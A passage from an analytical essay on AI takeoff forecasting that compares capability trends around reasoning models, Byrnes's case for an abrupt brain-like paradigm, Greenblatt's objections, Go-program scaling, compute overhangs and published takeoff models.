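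(135.8 − 130) ÷ 3.0 − 0.23 = about 1.7 years.

OpenAI's smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored slightly higher, at 136.6, which gives two years. The result depends heavily on where the earlier trend begins. The table also uses an older edition of the index, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, because that edition includes models from before 2023. Every trend ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

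| Start of the earlier trend | Edition of the index | Points per year | Jump to o1-preview, years | Jump to o1-mini, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | September 2026 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Older | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Older | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | September 2026 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

GPT-4 is an awkward starting point because it was far ahead of other models when it came out. It led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, so a trend that starts there mostly reflects other developers catching up. A trend that starts with Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4, covers less than four months of unusually quick gains. The trend from GPT-3.5 is probably the fairest of the three because it includes both the leap to GPT-4 and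 the slow year that followed. It puts the jump at about a year, close to the eleven months implied by the compute estimate.

None of these figures is precise. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3. That uncertainty alone means the jump could be anywhere from six months to almost three years on the trend from GPT-4. GPT-3.5's score is even less certain, with an interval from 104 to 122.

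The size of the jump also depends on OpenAI's decision to release a preview. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. If OpenAI had shown nothing before then, and no other developer had passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by then, the same calculation from GPT-4 would have given a jump of 3.7 years. The preview was a partial version of o1, and releasing it three months before the full model split one large step into two smaller ones.

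By contrast, METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks, did not jump when reasoning models arrived, and the faster growth came afterwards. On the older version of METR's test, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 18.7, so horizons were growing about 2.7-fold a year. That trend gives 23 minutes for the day o1-preview came out, and o1-preview's horizon was 22. Six weeks later, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still an ordinary LLM, reached 30. The full o1, at 39 minutes, was only about three months ahead of the trend.

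### When the acceleration began

Epoch's fitted lines show a jump of 4.7 points on 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year, so the jump equals about nine months of progress. But half of the ten models used to fit that line came out after o1-preview. From June 2024 to February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose at a rate of about 11 points a year, over three times as fast as between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may be because some non-reasoning models learned from reasoning models, as DeepSeek-V3 did, or because developers were using more reinforcement learning across all their models.

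In an older analysis, Epoch dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the best ECI score rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. But that analysis required the two trend lines to meet, so a jump in scores could appear only as an earlier change in slope. In Epoch's newer data, the line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other line in February 2024. An early change in slope and a September jump therefore describe much the same scores, and too few models set records in 2024 to choose between them with confidence.

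### Whether the tests changed as well

The index may also have exaggerated the acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, combines benchmarks with a simple model:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model scores 50 per cent if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 27 per cent if its capability is one unit lower, and 88 per cent if it is two units higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a single number for an AI's abilities for simplicity, but acknowledges that one number can't really capture them.

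*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the distances on this scale come mainly from the assumed curve. A different curve could keep the models in nearly the same order but space them differently. Expressing a jump in years cancels out uniform stretching of the scale, but not stretching that varies along it.

A more specific concern in the essay is timing. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Adding them gives more weight in the index to the skills reasoning models are best at, so general ability could seem to accelerate even if only these skills did. METR's test could be distorted in a similar way. The easiest quarter of its tasks are very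 short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects, which probably separate models more sharply. Models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time the trend steepened. If the longer tasks do separate models more sharply, the two measures share a distortion and don't confirm each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not change in this way, showed no acceleration.

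The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. A change of tests can't explain the whole jump, because o1 also did far better than GPT-4o on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems older than any of the new benchmarks. Reasoning models clearly improved suddenly at mathematics, but it is less clear that their general ability advanced by as many years' worth of progress as the ECI implies.

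### The frontier since o1

After the jump, progress on the ECI was very steady. From o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, the record rose 14.8 points a year. Continuing at that rate from GPT-5, it would have reached 166 in early September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives its score as 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

The trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, would have reached only 137 by then, about what o1-mini scored two years earlier. Astra was almost ten years ahead of that trend, and still five years ahead of the trend from GPT-3.5. Most of this lead comes from the kink. By September 2026, Epoch's line for reasoning models was 20 points above the extended line for other models, and the original jump accounted for less than 5 of those points.

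Time horizons have grown faster too. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the rate since 2024 at about tenfold a year, based on METR's updated test. On that test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes less than three months later.

The same essay predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute. While that share is small, a developer can increase reinforcement learning tenfold without using much more compute in total. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 took about a tenth as much compute as pre-training. A slide from xAI implied that Grok 4, released three months later, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. After that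 point, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but this kink may still turn out to be temporary.

### Evidence for both sides

Reasoning models are good evidence that developers can combine a new method with existing models, and they soon did so fully. Epoch treats every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, doesn't let users turn reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

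The climb also passed through many intermediate versions. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader on the ECI since February 2024, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks. The jump was probably equal to one or two years of progress, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and smaller than the jump from AlexNet. This fits Greenblatt's claim, which allowed for a bend in the trend.

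But the early versions did not make the old trend a good forecast. Chain-of-thought prompting and STaR had been public for more than two years, yet the scores from 2023 did not show how much reinforcement learning would add. A forecast made in mid-2024 by extending those scores would have been a year or two behind within three months, and five to ten years behind by September 2026. Watching the new models closely for a year would have corrected the forecast, because the new trend was so steady. That works only if superintelligence is still more than a year away when the new method appears.

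Reasoning training was also about as easy to combine with LLMs as a new method could be. It needed no new architecture, started from already trained weights and cost a small fraction of the original training run. Even so, it at least doubled the rate of progress on three of Epoch's four measures. A method that shared less with LLMs could have a much larger or much smaller effect.

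## The case for an abrupt arrival

Reasoning training used almost nothing that LLM developers didn't already have. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects the next paradigm to share far less with LLMs. He thinks someone will eventually find a learning algorithm like the human brain's, and that AI built on it will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five steps:

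1. LLMs will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them.
2. The human brain proves that a simpler and more efficient learning algorithm exists.
3. Training a human-level AI with such an algorithm takes roughly the compute of one consumer graphics card.
4. Once a system of this kind does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from ASI.
5. That research takes 0 to 2 years, and developers deploy little or nothing in the meantime.

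Byrnes states the first step as a belief and does not defend it in the essay. His example of something LLMs can't do is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

People can do such things, which Byrnes takes as evidence for a better algorithm. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can work it out. That brain design evolved for life on the African savannah, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. People also depend less on examples than LLMs do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, but Byrnes expects that an LLM trained on text without grammar would never produce any.

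The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but we can't infer from the brain how many steps people will need to find the algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then break through suddenly, though he lists exceptions that include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. Its proof may turn out to be short and elegant even though finding it will have taken more than a century.

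He bases his compute estimate on his views about which calculations the brain performs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and he expects human-level AI to need a thousand times less, or about 2 × 10^22. A single gaming card might need many months for this, so he imagines researchers using about ten H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips, for a couple of weeks. Ten H100s can do at most about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks, so his figures roughly agree. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that much compute.

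### What comes before and after the threshold

The 30 person-years begin when a system first does something clearly relevant to AGI, such as helping with AI research, opening up a huge market or just seeming intelligent. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which LLMs lead to ASI, puts millions of person-years of research in the same interval. Byrnes accepts that reaching that starting point may take a great deal of work and that weaker versions will exist along the way. They might run toy demonstrations, win on a few benchmarks or even make money in robotics. He compares them with probabilistic programming, a branch of computing that has some enthusiastic supporters and commercial uses but that most people in AI ignore.

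He can therefore accept Greenblatt's premise that a weaker version comes first, but he denies that many people will notice it or find it useful. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published in 2026 as *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the new paradigm to a rocket. A new heat tile for rockets doesn't improve aeroplanes, and he thinks people dismiss research on new paradigms because it likewise doesn't improve LLMs.

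He expects so little work to remain after the threshold because anything that could keep the system from ASI would probably have kept it from the threshold too. To reach the threshold, the system must already use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Developers can then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. If the remaining research took 30 person-years, a team of 15 would finish it in two years. At the other extreme, a single training run might take the system past both the threshold and ASI in the same week. The resulting ASI could learn any new subject far faster and more deeply than a person, though it would not know everything at first.

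Byrnes gives several reasons why developers would deploy very little during this period. Engineers who prepare the current model for customers could instead be making the next one much better. The developers need little compute, so they aren't under pressure to earn money for more. They may also have safety or ethical worries, or need time to find out what they have built.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. *Foom & Doom 1* uses a formula of Nick Bostrom's to explain why:

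rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

If effort is 100 and difficulty is 10, the rate of progress is 10. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually expect AI to take over the research and raise the effort to, for example, 1,000, which gives a rate of 100. Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall to 1 when researchers find the right paradigm, which also gives a rate of 100, with the same people doing the work. He thinks AI would probably improve itself at some point, but this would only shorten the end of an already short period.

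### Naming the bottleneck

If speed, scale and copying are such easy ways to improve an AI, developers could use them before it reaches human level. Running on more chips might compensate for a mediocre algorithm, and the AI's abilities would then rise gradually, as Christiano expects. Byrnes replies that for progress to stay smooth, some ingredient must be slow to improve. He can't think of one that would let the new paradigm do impressive things that clearly lead towards AGI, yet keep it short of ASI through hundreds of person-years of experiments.

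He considers several possible sources of delay. Training runs might be slow, but he thinks researchers would rather spend a few months speeding up the algorithm than wait a year for one run. There might be ten thousand small obstacles instead of one large one, but he finds that hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence has a fairly simple core. If researchers get stuck on details, they can consult what he calls a neuroscience overhang, some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. A developer might also choose to go slowly, but that requires excellent secrecy and a long lead over everyone else, and he thinks it would gain months at best.

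A commenter on the essay suggested that learning from other people might be the bottleneck. LLMs may slow down near human level because they imitate human text, and a brain-like AI that also learned from people, though differently, could slow down there for some of the same reasons. Byrnes would presumably answer that people have repeatedly gone beyond what their teachers knew. But it took them many generations to build modern science, and an AI might also progress more slowly once it passed what humans know and had to make its own discoveries.

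The lack of a named bottleneck is weak evidence that progress will be fast, though it is reasonable to ask for one. Engineers often discover what limits a design only when they reach the limit. MiniMax, for example, didn't learn that its hybrid model was bad at connecting several facts until it had made the model larger. Progress can also be smooth without one large obstacle. Five unrelated problems, solved one after another at six months each, would take two and a half years.

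### Closing a thousandfold gap

Greenblatt expects an early version to be already better than top experts at some particular tasks, but a thousand times less efficient than the human brain. He thinks this inefficiency would be a bottleneck because researchers would take a while to remove it.

He doesn't calculate how long, but there are rates from LLM progress for comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues inferred a rate of about threefold a year from falling prices, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year.

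MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the training compute needed for a particular level of ability falls. It finds much faster progress, a 16-fold or 60-fold gain a year depending on the method of averaging. Closing Greenblatt's gap is this kind of catch-up, since in his scenario a system that uses compute inefficiently has already reached expert level and others have to match it with less compute.

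| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | 6.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 5.0 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 2.5 |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 1.7 |

Even at the fastest rate, closing the gap would take more than a year and a half. That is consistent with Greenblatt's claim that it would take a while, provided these rates carry over, which they may not. MIRI expects about a 20-fold gain in the next year but gives an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A 1,000-fold gain would take ten years at the low end of that range and sixteen months at the high end.

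Byrnes doubts that LLMs are any guide to a new paradigm. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that any long series of efficiency gains in LLMs comes from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not share. Millidge (2025) supports part of this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He thinks much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better training data, though he bases this on experience and presents no detailed evidence.

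If they are right, the table doesn't apply, but the gap would not necessarily close any faster. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm of LLMs becomes 30 per cent more efficient each year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold improvement would take 26 years. He doesn't expect the gap to take that long to close, because he expects researchers to want faster experiments and so to remove most of the waste before a brain-like AI does anything impressive. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how wasteful the first impressive version will be, which we can't learn from the history of LLM efficiency.

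### From skilled to superhuman at Go

Both use the board game Go as evidence. The first AlphaGo, which was initially trained on human games, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, needed only three days of training to win 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

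Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will resemble AlphaZero, because it also has to reach human level without copying people. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, he says, but making it strongly superhuman then took very little more. Greenblatt points out that programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill in both chess and Go. Programmers had also used human games and rules of thumb to build fairly good programs long before any were superhuman.

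How fast Go programs improved depends on which stretch of progress is timed. Go programs as a whole took decades to get from beginner level to beating the best people. AlphaGo took five months to get from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero went from strong human play to superhuman play in about a day, within a single training run and without any new ideas from its designers. If a new paradigm's early versions can do useful work, its progress may look gradual, like that of Go programs as a whole. If LLMs are better at everything until the new system is nearly finished, the public may see only a final jump like AlphaGo Zero's.

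DeepMind's paper also includes a direct test of imitation, using a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's but trained on human games. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Imitation did bring an earlier start, as Greenblatt would expect, but in this case by less than a day.

In a day, a Go program can play a huge number of games against itself and learn for certain who won each one. A system that had to learn how to run a company or a laboratory would get results far more slowly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) similarly objected that Go has properties most fields lack, so takeoff should at first be much slower than AlphaZero suggests. Byrnes replied that he had used Go to make a different point and referred to his earlier essay for his views on takeoff.

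Greenblatt measures AlphaGo Zero's climb in compute instead of time. In DeepMind's graph, its rating was about 2,400 after 15 hours of training, close to that of the thousandth-best human, and about 4,000 after 40 hours, somewhat above that of the best. Training for 40 hours takes 2.7 times as much compute as training for 15. If between 100,000 and a million people play Go and their skill follows a bell curve, the thousandth-best and the best are 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations apart. This comes to about 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute.

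He lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4, because a single run can make progress look faster than it is. A network sized for a long run does worse in its early hours than a smaller one would. Developers also tend to shrink the training steps late in a run, which can raise performance quickly. DeepMind's final AlphaGo Zero, which had a larger network, seems to have used more compute to reach the same two ratings.

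On Greenblatt's scale, a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median, the best human is 4.5 above it, and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above it. The gap between skilled and strongly superhuman is therefore 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 standard deviations, closing that gap takes 10^(5.5 ÷ 4), or about 24 times as much compute. If each adds only 2, it takes 10^(5.5 ÷ 2), or about 560 times as much. Greenblatt's own range of 30 to 300 times is about right, though slightly narrower than his inputs imply.

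His definition of strongly superhuman is also very demanding. After 40 days of training, the final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185, which is only about one and a half standard deviations above the best human on the same scale, though it would win almost every game with that lead. If that counts as strongly superhuman, the range falls to between 10 and 100 times.

Go may not be typical in this respect either. Greenblatt expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute when it is matching top humans. At that rate, the climb of 5.5 standard deviations would need about 38,000 times as much compute. But he can imagine the gain rising to between 4 and 6 by the time of AGI, which would take AI through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. He considers this unlikely, but it doesn't require a small team or a single graphics card.

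### Compute that already exists

A 30-fold or 300-fold increase in compute can take years or almost no time, depending on whether the chips already exist. If compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, a 30-fold increase would take about two and a half years and a 300-fold increase about four. But developers have already built large data centres for LLMs. A company with a better method could move it from a small test to a large cluster as soon as its engineers had adapted the software. Forecasters call this existing hardware a compute overhang.

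The table shows how much an overhang could shorten the time a new system takes to go from matching the best human to being 3 standard deviations better. The times are based on the assumptions that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that an efficiency gain helps as much as the same increase in compute.

| Gain in skill per tenfold compute | Increase needed | No spare compute | 10 times as much ready to use | 100 times as much ready to use |
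|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 5.6 times | 1.6 years | at once | at once |
| 2 standard deviations | 32 times | 3.1 years | 1.0 year | at once |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 316 times | 5.2 years | 3.1 years | 1.0 year |

"At once" still includes the time needed for a training run. With a hundredfold overhang, even the slowest climb in the table takes a year instead of five. The overhang also removes much of the protection that a thousandfold gap in efficiency seems to offer. Developers only need to make the new method efficient enough for ASI to fit on the largest cluster they can get, not as efficient as the brain. They can reduce the compute it needs afterwards.

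Greenblatt accepts much of this. He says developers could scale up an inefficient early version quite fast if data centres for LLMs were already available, but progress would be much slower once they had to wait for factories to make more chips. His prediction of more than a year's notice covers the time from when a large cluster can automate much of AI research to when a gaming card can train a superintelligence. ASI could arrive on a large cluster well before that period ends.

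Spare compute can also help partial versions appear sooner. If Byrnes is right that an efficient brain-like AI needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach human level, Greenblatt's early version, at a thousand times as much, would need 2 × 10^25, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Large developers have enough compute for this, so they could build a wasteful expert-level system long before anyone found an efficient one. If the largest available computer were a thousand times smaller, nobody could build an expert-level system until the method was as efficient as the brain.

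However, someone has to try the inefficient version at that scale. The researchers Byrnes worries about experiment with toy models and publish the results online, and they may not be able to persuade a large company to lend them a cluster. In that case, spare compute keeps accumulating while the method improves in small tests. When the method produces something impressive, the first well-funded attempt could use all the efficiency gains and spare compute at once. How abrupt the change was would depend partly on how long large developers had ignored the method.

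An overhang also affects how many copies of an AI can run after training. Byrnes expects that when AGI arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. The amount of work AI could do might therefore rise very suddenly, even if its ability rose gradually.

### LLMs and the missing ability

If LLMs reach ASI first, it doesn't matter much how abruptly a successor would have arrived. In the interview with Shapira, Byrnes said he used to predict that LLMs would plateau, but had realised this was never the right word, because chess programs haven't plateaued and still can't do anything except play chess. He now says LLMs will always fall short of people in certain respects. He admitted that, if forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated what LLMs could do.

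Above all, he thinks LLMs lack the ability to form new concepts, absorb them and build further concepts on them over months and years. He imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. People in a comparable position invented language, science and the world economy. He doubts that LLMs would get far, because they can keep new ideas only in the text they are currently reading and don't add them to their weights. By the summer of 2026 he still held that LLMs would never have this ability, "not now and not ever", but he had become less sure what lacking it would prevent them from doing in practice. He was confident that they couldn't colonise the galaxy, and he leaned towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity.

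He supports this with a calculation about how much reinforcement learning adds to an LLM. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a hard problem. Learning from human text might raise that chance to 1 in 1,000, which is about 322 doublings. Reinforcement learning might then raise it to 90 per cent, which is only about 10 more. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned everything by reinforcement. The 1 in 10^100 figure is invented, but the second step is loosely based on an experiment in which LLMs without reasoning training could usually solve the same problems as LLMs with it, given up to a thousand or so attempts. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* acknowledges that the experiment used older, open models and that another paper claims the opposite. Counting doublings also treats them all as equally valuable, although a model becomes far more useful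 when it goes from rarely succeeding to nearly always succeeding.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily, which one would not expect if LLMs were close to a general limit. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra, which held the index's record in September 2026, also led on mathematics benchmarks, though not on software engineering. LLMs have also proved new mathematical results, which counts against Byrnes's remark that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done. He answers that mathematicians can follow the recent proofs quickly with concepts they already have. He contrasts this with the two centuries in which mathematicians developed number theory from almost nothing into a huge body of connected ideas.

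These results show that LLMs can do more than repeat what they have read, which Byrnes doesn't dispute. His claim is harder to test, since no benchmark in the index measures whether an AI can spend years developing a new field. But he has made some predictions that researchers could check fairly cheaply. He expects that if he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and published nothing about it, he could use it better than an LLM could. He also expects that an LLM using a joystick to control an oddly shaped robot would still do so badly after a month of practice, unless the LLM had further reinforcement learning.

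Progress on continual learning would count against him more directly. A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, an essay about this supposed limit, cited several promising results. One was Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. It turns a document into a small update to a model's weights. This solves part of the problem, but absorbing a finished document is much easier than deciding which of your own new ideas are correct.

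Another commenter on the interview pointed out that humanity has progressed over thousands of years by having each generation teach the next, without any one person learning for that long. LLMs could do the same. If a million copies of one model each gained a week of experience, its successor could train on about 19,000 years of it. Byrnes replied that the successor would absorb the copies' mistakes, and later generations would become more and more confident in wrong ideas. A third participant thought this might not happen if the copies ran experiments and checked their results with people before anyone used those results for training. Scientists correct their errors in much the same way. Byrnes's objection is therefore strongest in fields where nobody can check an idea. It is much weaker in software and mathematics, where ideas are easier to check and LLMs are already improving fastest.

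### If LLMs find the new paradigm

LLMs could also fall short of ASI and still discover the method that reaches it. Byrnes doesn't expect this. He thinks LLMs will help researchers as search engines and programming tools do, but won't become independent researchers. He also isn't sure it would matter to him if LLMs did make the discovery, because he is most concerned with the period after it, and plenty of people already work on the dangers of LLMs.

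Whether LLMs invent the new paradigm would matter a great deal to a forecaster. LLMs that could do so would already be doing much of the world's AI research, and their progress up to that point would probably be visible in benchmarks and in the economy. The discovery would also be more likely to happen inside a large company, which can afford to run many agents, than in a small group that nobody is watching. The world would thus have had years of warning that something extreme was possible, though little of it would concern the new method itself.

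The final stretch might be even shorter than Byrnes expects. A thousand agents, each as productive as a human researcher, would do 30 person-years of work in 11 days. Experiments would slow them down, since more agents can't make one training run finish sooner. If they needed ten consecutive two-week runs, the work would take about five months. But the agents' company would already have a large cluster, so they could scale up a successful method immediately.

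Automating AI research would also weaken Greenblatt's reason for expecting the efficiency gap to last. He thinks researchers are unlikely to get everything working as soon as they understand the brain in outline, especially before AI can automate AI research. But he expects an early version of the new paradigm to automate large parts of that research while it still needs a huge cluster. That version could then help make itself more efficient. If it made research ten times as fast, and experiments kept pace, a gap that people would have needed six years to close would close in about seven months.

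## How forecasts can allow for a new paradigm

Two prominent numerical models of takeoff don't treat the arrival of a new paradigm as a separate event. In both, progress speeds up because AI does more of the research, and new methods count only as part of the general improvement in software. The forecasters then adjust the results by hand for whatever the models leave out.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

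Tom Davidson published the older model in January 2023, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson assumed, rather than derived, that ability rises continuously with effective compute. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

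The length of that period depends heavily on how much more effective compute the later AI needs. Davidson had only indirect evidence, which Scott Alexander reviewed on Astral Codex Ten. Differences in brain size between people suggest a gap of less than tenfold. GPT-4 took about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, but the improvement seemed smaller than going from doing a fifth of all tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of more than a hundredfold. Davidson settled on a range from ten to a billion, with most weight near 10,000.

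In the model, effective compute at first grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take one year to close, a 10,000-fold gap four years and a billionfold gap nine. Investors shorten the wait by spending more once AI impresses them, and AI shortens it by helping with research. Chip factories and long training runs limit how much this helps, since even 100 million AI researchers have to wait for a run to finish. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, and he expected superintelligence one to twelve months later. Progress can therefore be continuous and still leave people very little time.

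Davidson's critics replied that somebody might find a method much better than deep learning, which would make these calculations about compute irrelevant. Davidson accepted the possibility but put the probability of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human range at only about 6 per cent. Alexander concluded that the model describes how the current paradigm will proceed. He added that a sufficiently new method might need less compute from the start, so somebody could discover it at any time.

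Such a method could shorten the three-year estimate. If a new method suddenly made training 1,000 times as efficient when AI could do 20 per cent of tasks, the remaining gap in effective compute would shrink from 10,000-fold to tenfold. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the gap would close in one year instead of four. If the same gain arrived steadily over three years, through a series of partial versions, effective compute would grow a hundredfold a year and the gap would close in two years. Takeoff would then last twice as long as after a sudden discovery, but half as long as without the new method.

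### The AI Futures Project's model

The other model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons instead of estimating the compute a human-level AI would need. In the model, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The trend can speed up if AI accelerates research or longer tasks become easier to master, and slow down if compute grows more slowly.

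In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, considered modelling new paradigms more explicitly, by giving them a percentage chance each year of changing the slope of the horizon trend. He thought the most plausible limits of LLMs were their difficulty with continual learning and the amount of data they need. But he thought much larger LLMs might automate AI research without overcoming either limit, and that paradigm shifts would follow soon afterwards. In that case, the new paradigm would result from takeoff rather than cause it.

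Kokotajlo also suspected that takeoff would be extremely fast if AGI took a long time to arrive, because of the compute overhang and because the first methods to succeed would probably be inefficient, leaving much to improve. A forecaster who predicts a later date for AGI because a new paradigm is missing should therefore also consider predicting a faster takeoff.

His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. A margin like this can cover the delay while people look for a new paradigm, but it doesn't represent how the rate of progress changes once they find it.

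In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

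Suppose a new method arrives after a year and halves the doubling time. The remaining growth then takes less than five months instead of nine, and the total falls from 21 months to 17. If the new method never arrived but the present uplift were 1.2, the top of the range that a METR study measured, the total would be 33 months. For a forecast this short, an error in the estimate of present uplift can matter more than missing a moderate kink in the trend.

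Revenue, uplift and time horizons gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three trends come from LLMs, so their agreement provides little evidence about when a different kind of AI would arrive or how quickly it would improve.

### What surveys leave out

A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether respondents gave a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability.

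Even a stable date would not show whether people expected a new paradigm. Someone who expects LLMs to improve slowly and someone who expects a sudden breakthrough in 2045 could give the same answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, does separate people who expect current designs to reach AGI by the early 2030s from those who think deep learning needs a paradigm shift and expect AGI within a few decades. But those groups disagree about timing, while Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about what a paradigm shift would do to the trend. To capture their dispute, a survey would need separate questions about the shift and its effect.

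### Alexander's rule for timing

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates when the next paradigm will arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. To turn this into probabilities, assume that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the current paradigm's lifetime. If a paradigm that has lasted a years goes on for more than another t years, the present falls within the first a ÷ (a + t) of its life. The chance of that is a ÷ (a + t), so

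chance of a new paradigm within t years = 1 − a ÷ (a + t) = t ÷ (t + a).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of a comparable advance is therefore 3 ÷ 12, or 25 per cent, within three years, and 9 ÷ 18, or 50 per cent, within nine. The table compares these chances with those from two other starting points.

| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
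|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 33% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 10% | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 6% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

Counting from 2024, when reasoning models appeared, more than doubles the chance of another advance within three years, but that advance would only have to be as large as reasoning models were. Since people disagree about how large a change AGI requires, the rule can support almost any date. When counted from the transformer, it also leaves a 10 per cent chance that nothing comparable appears for another 81 years.

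Alexander treats these waiting times as an upper bound. He expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will increasingly help them. That is reasonable if more effort leads to more discoveries of the kind a new paradigm needs. But most of those researchers work on LLMs, and the rule doesn't account for how hard the remaining problem is. The rule is most useful as a warning against assuming that a new paradigm must be decades away.

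### Whether it would continue at the same rate

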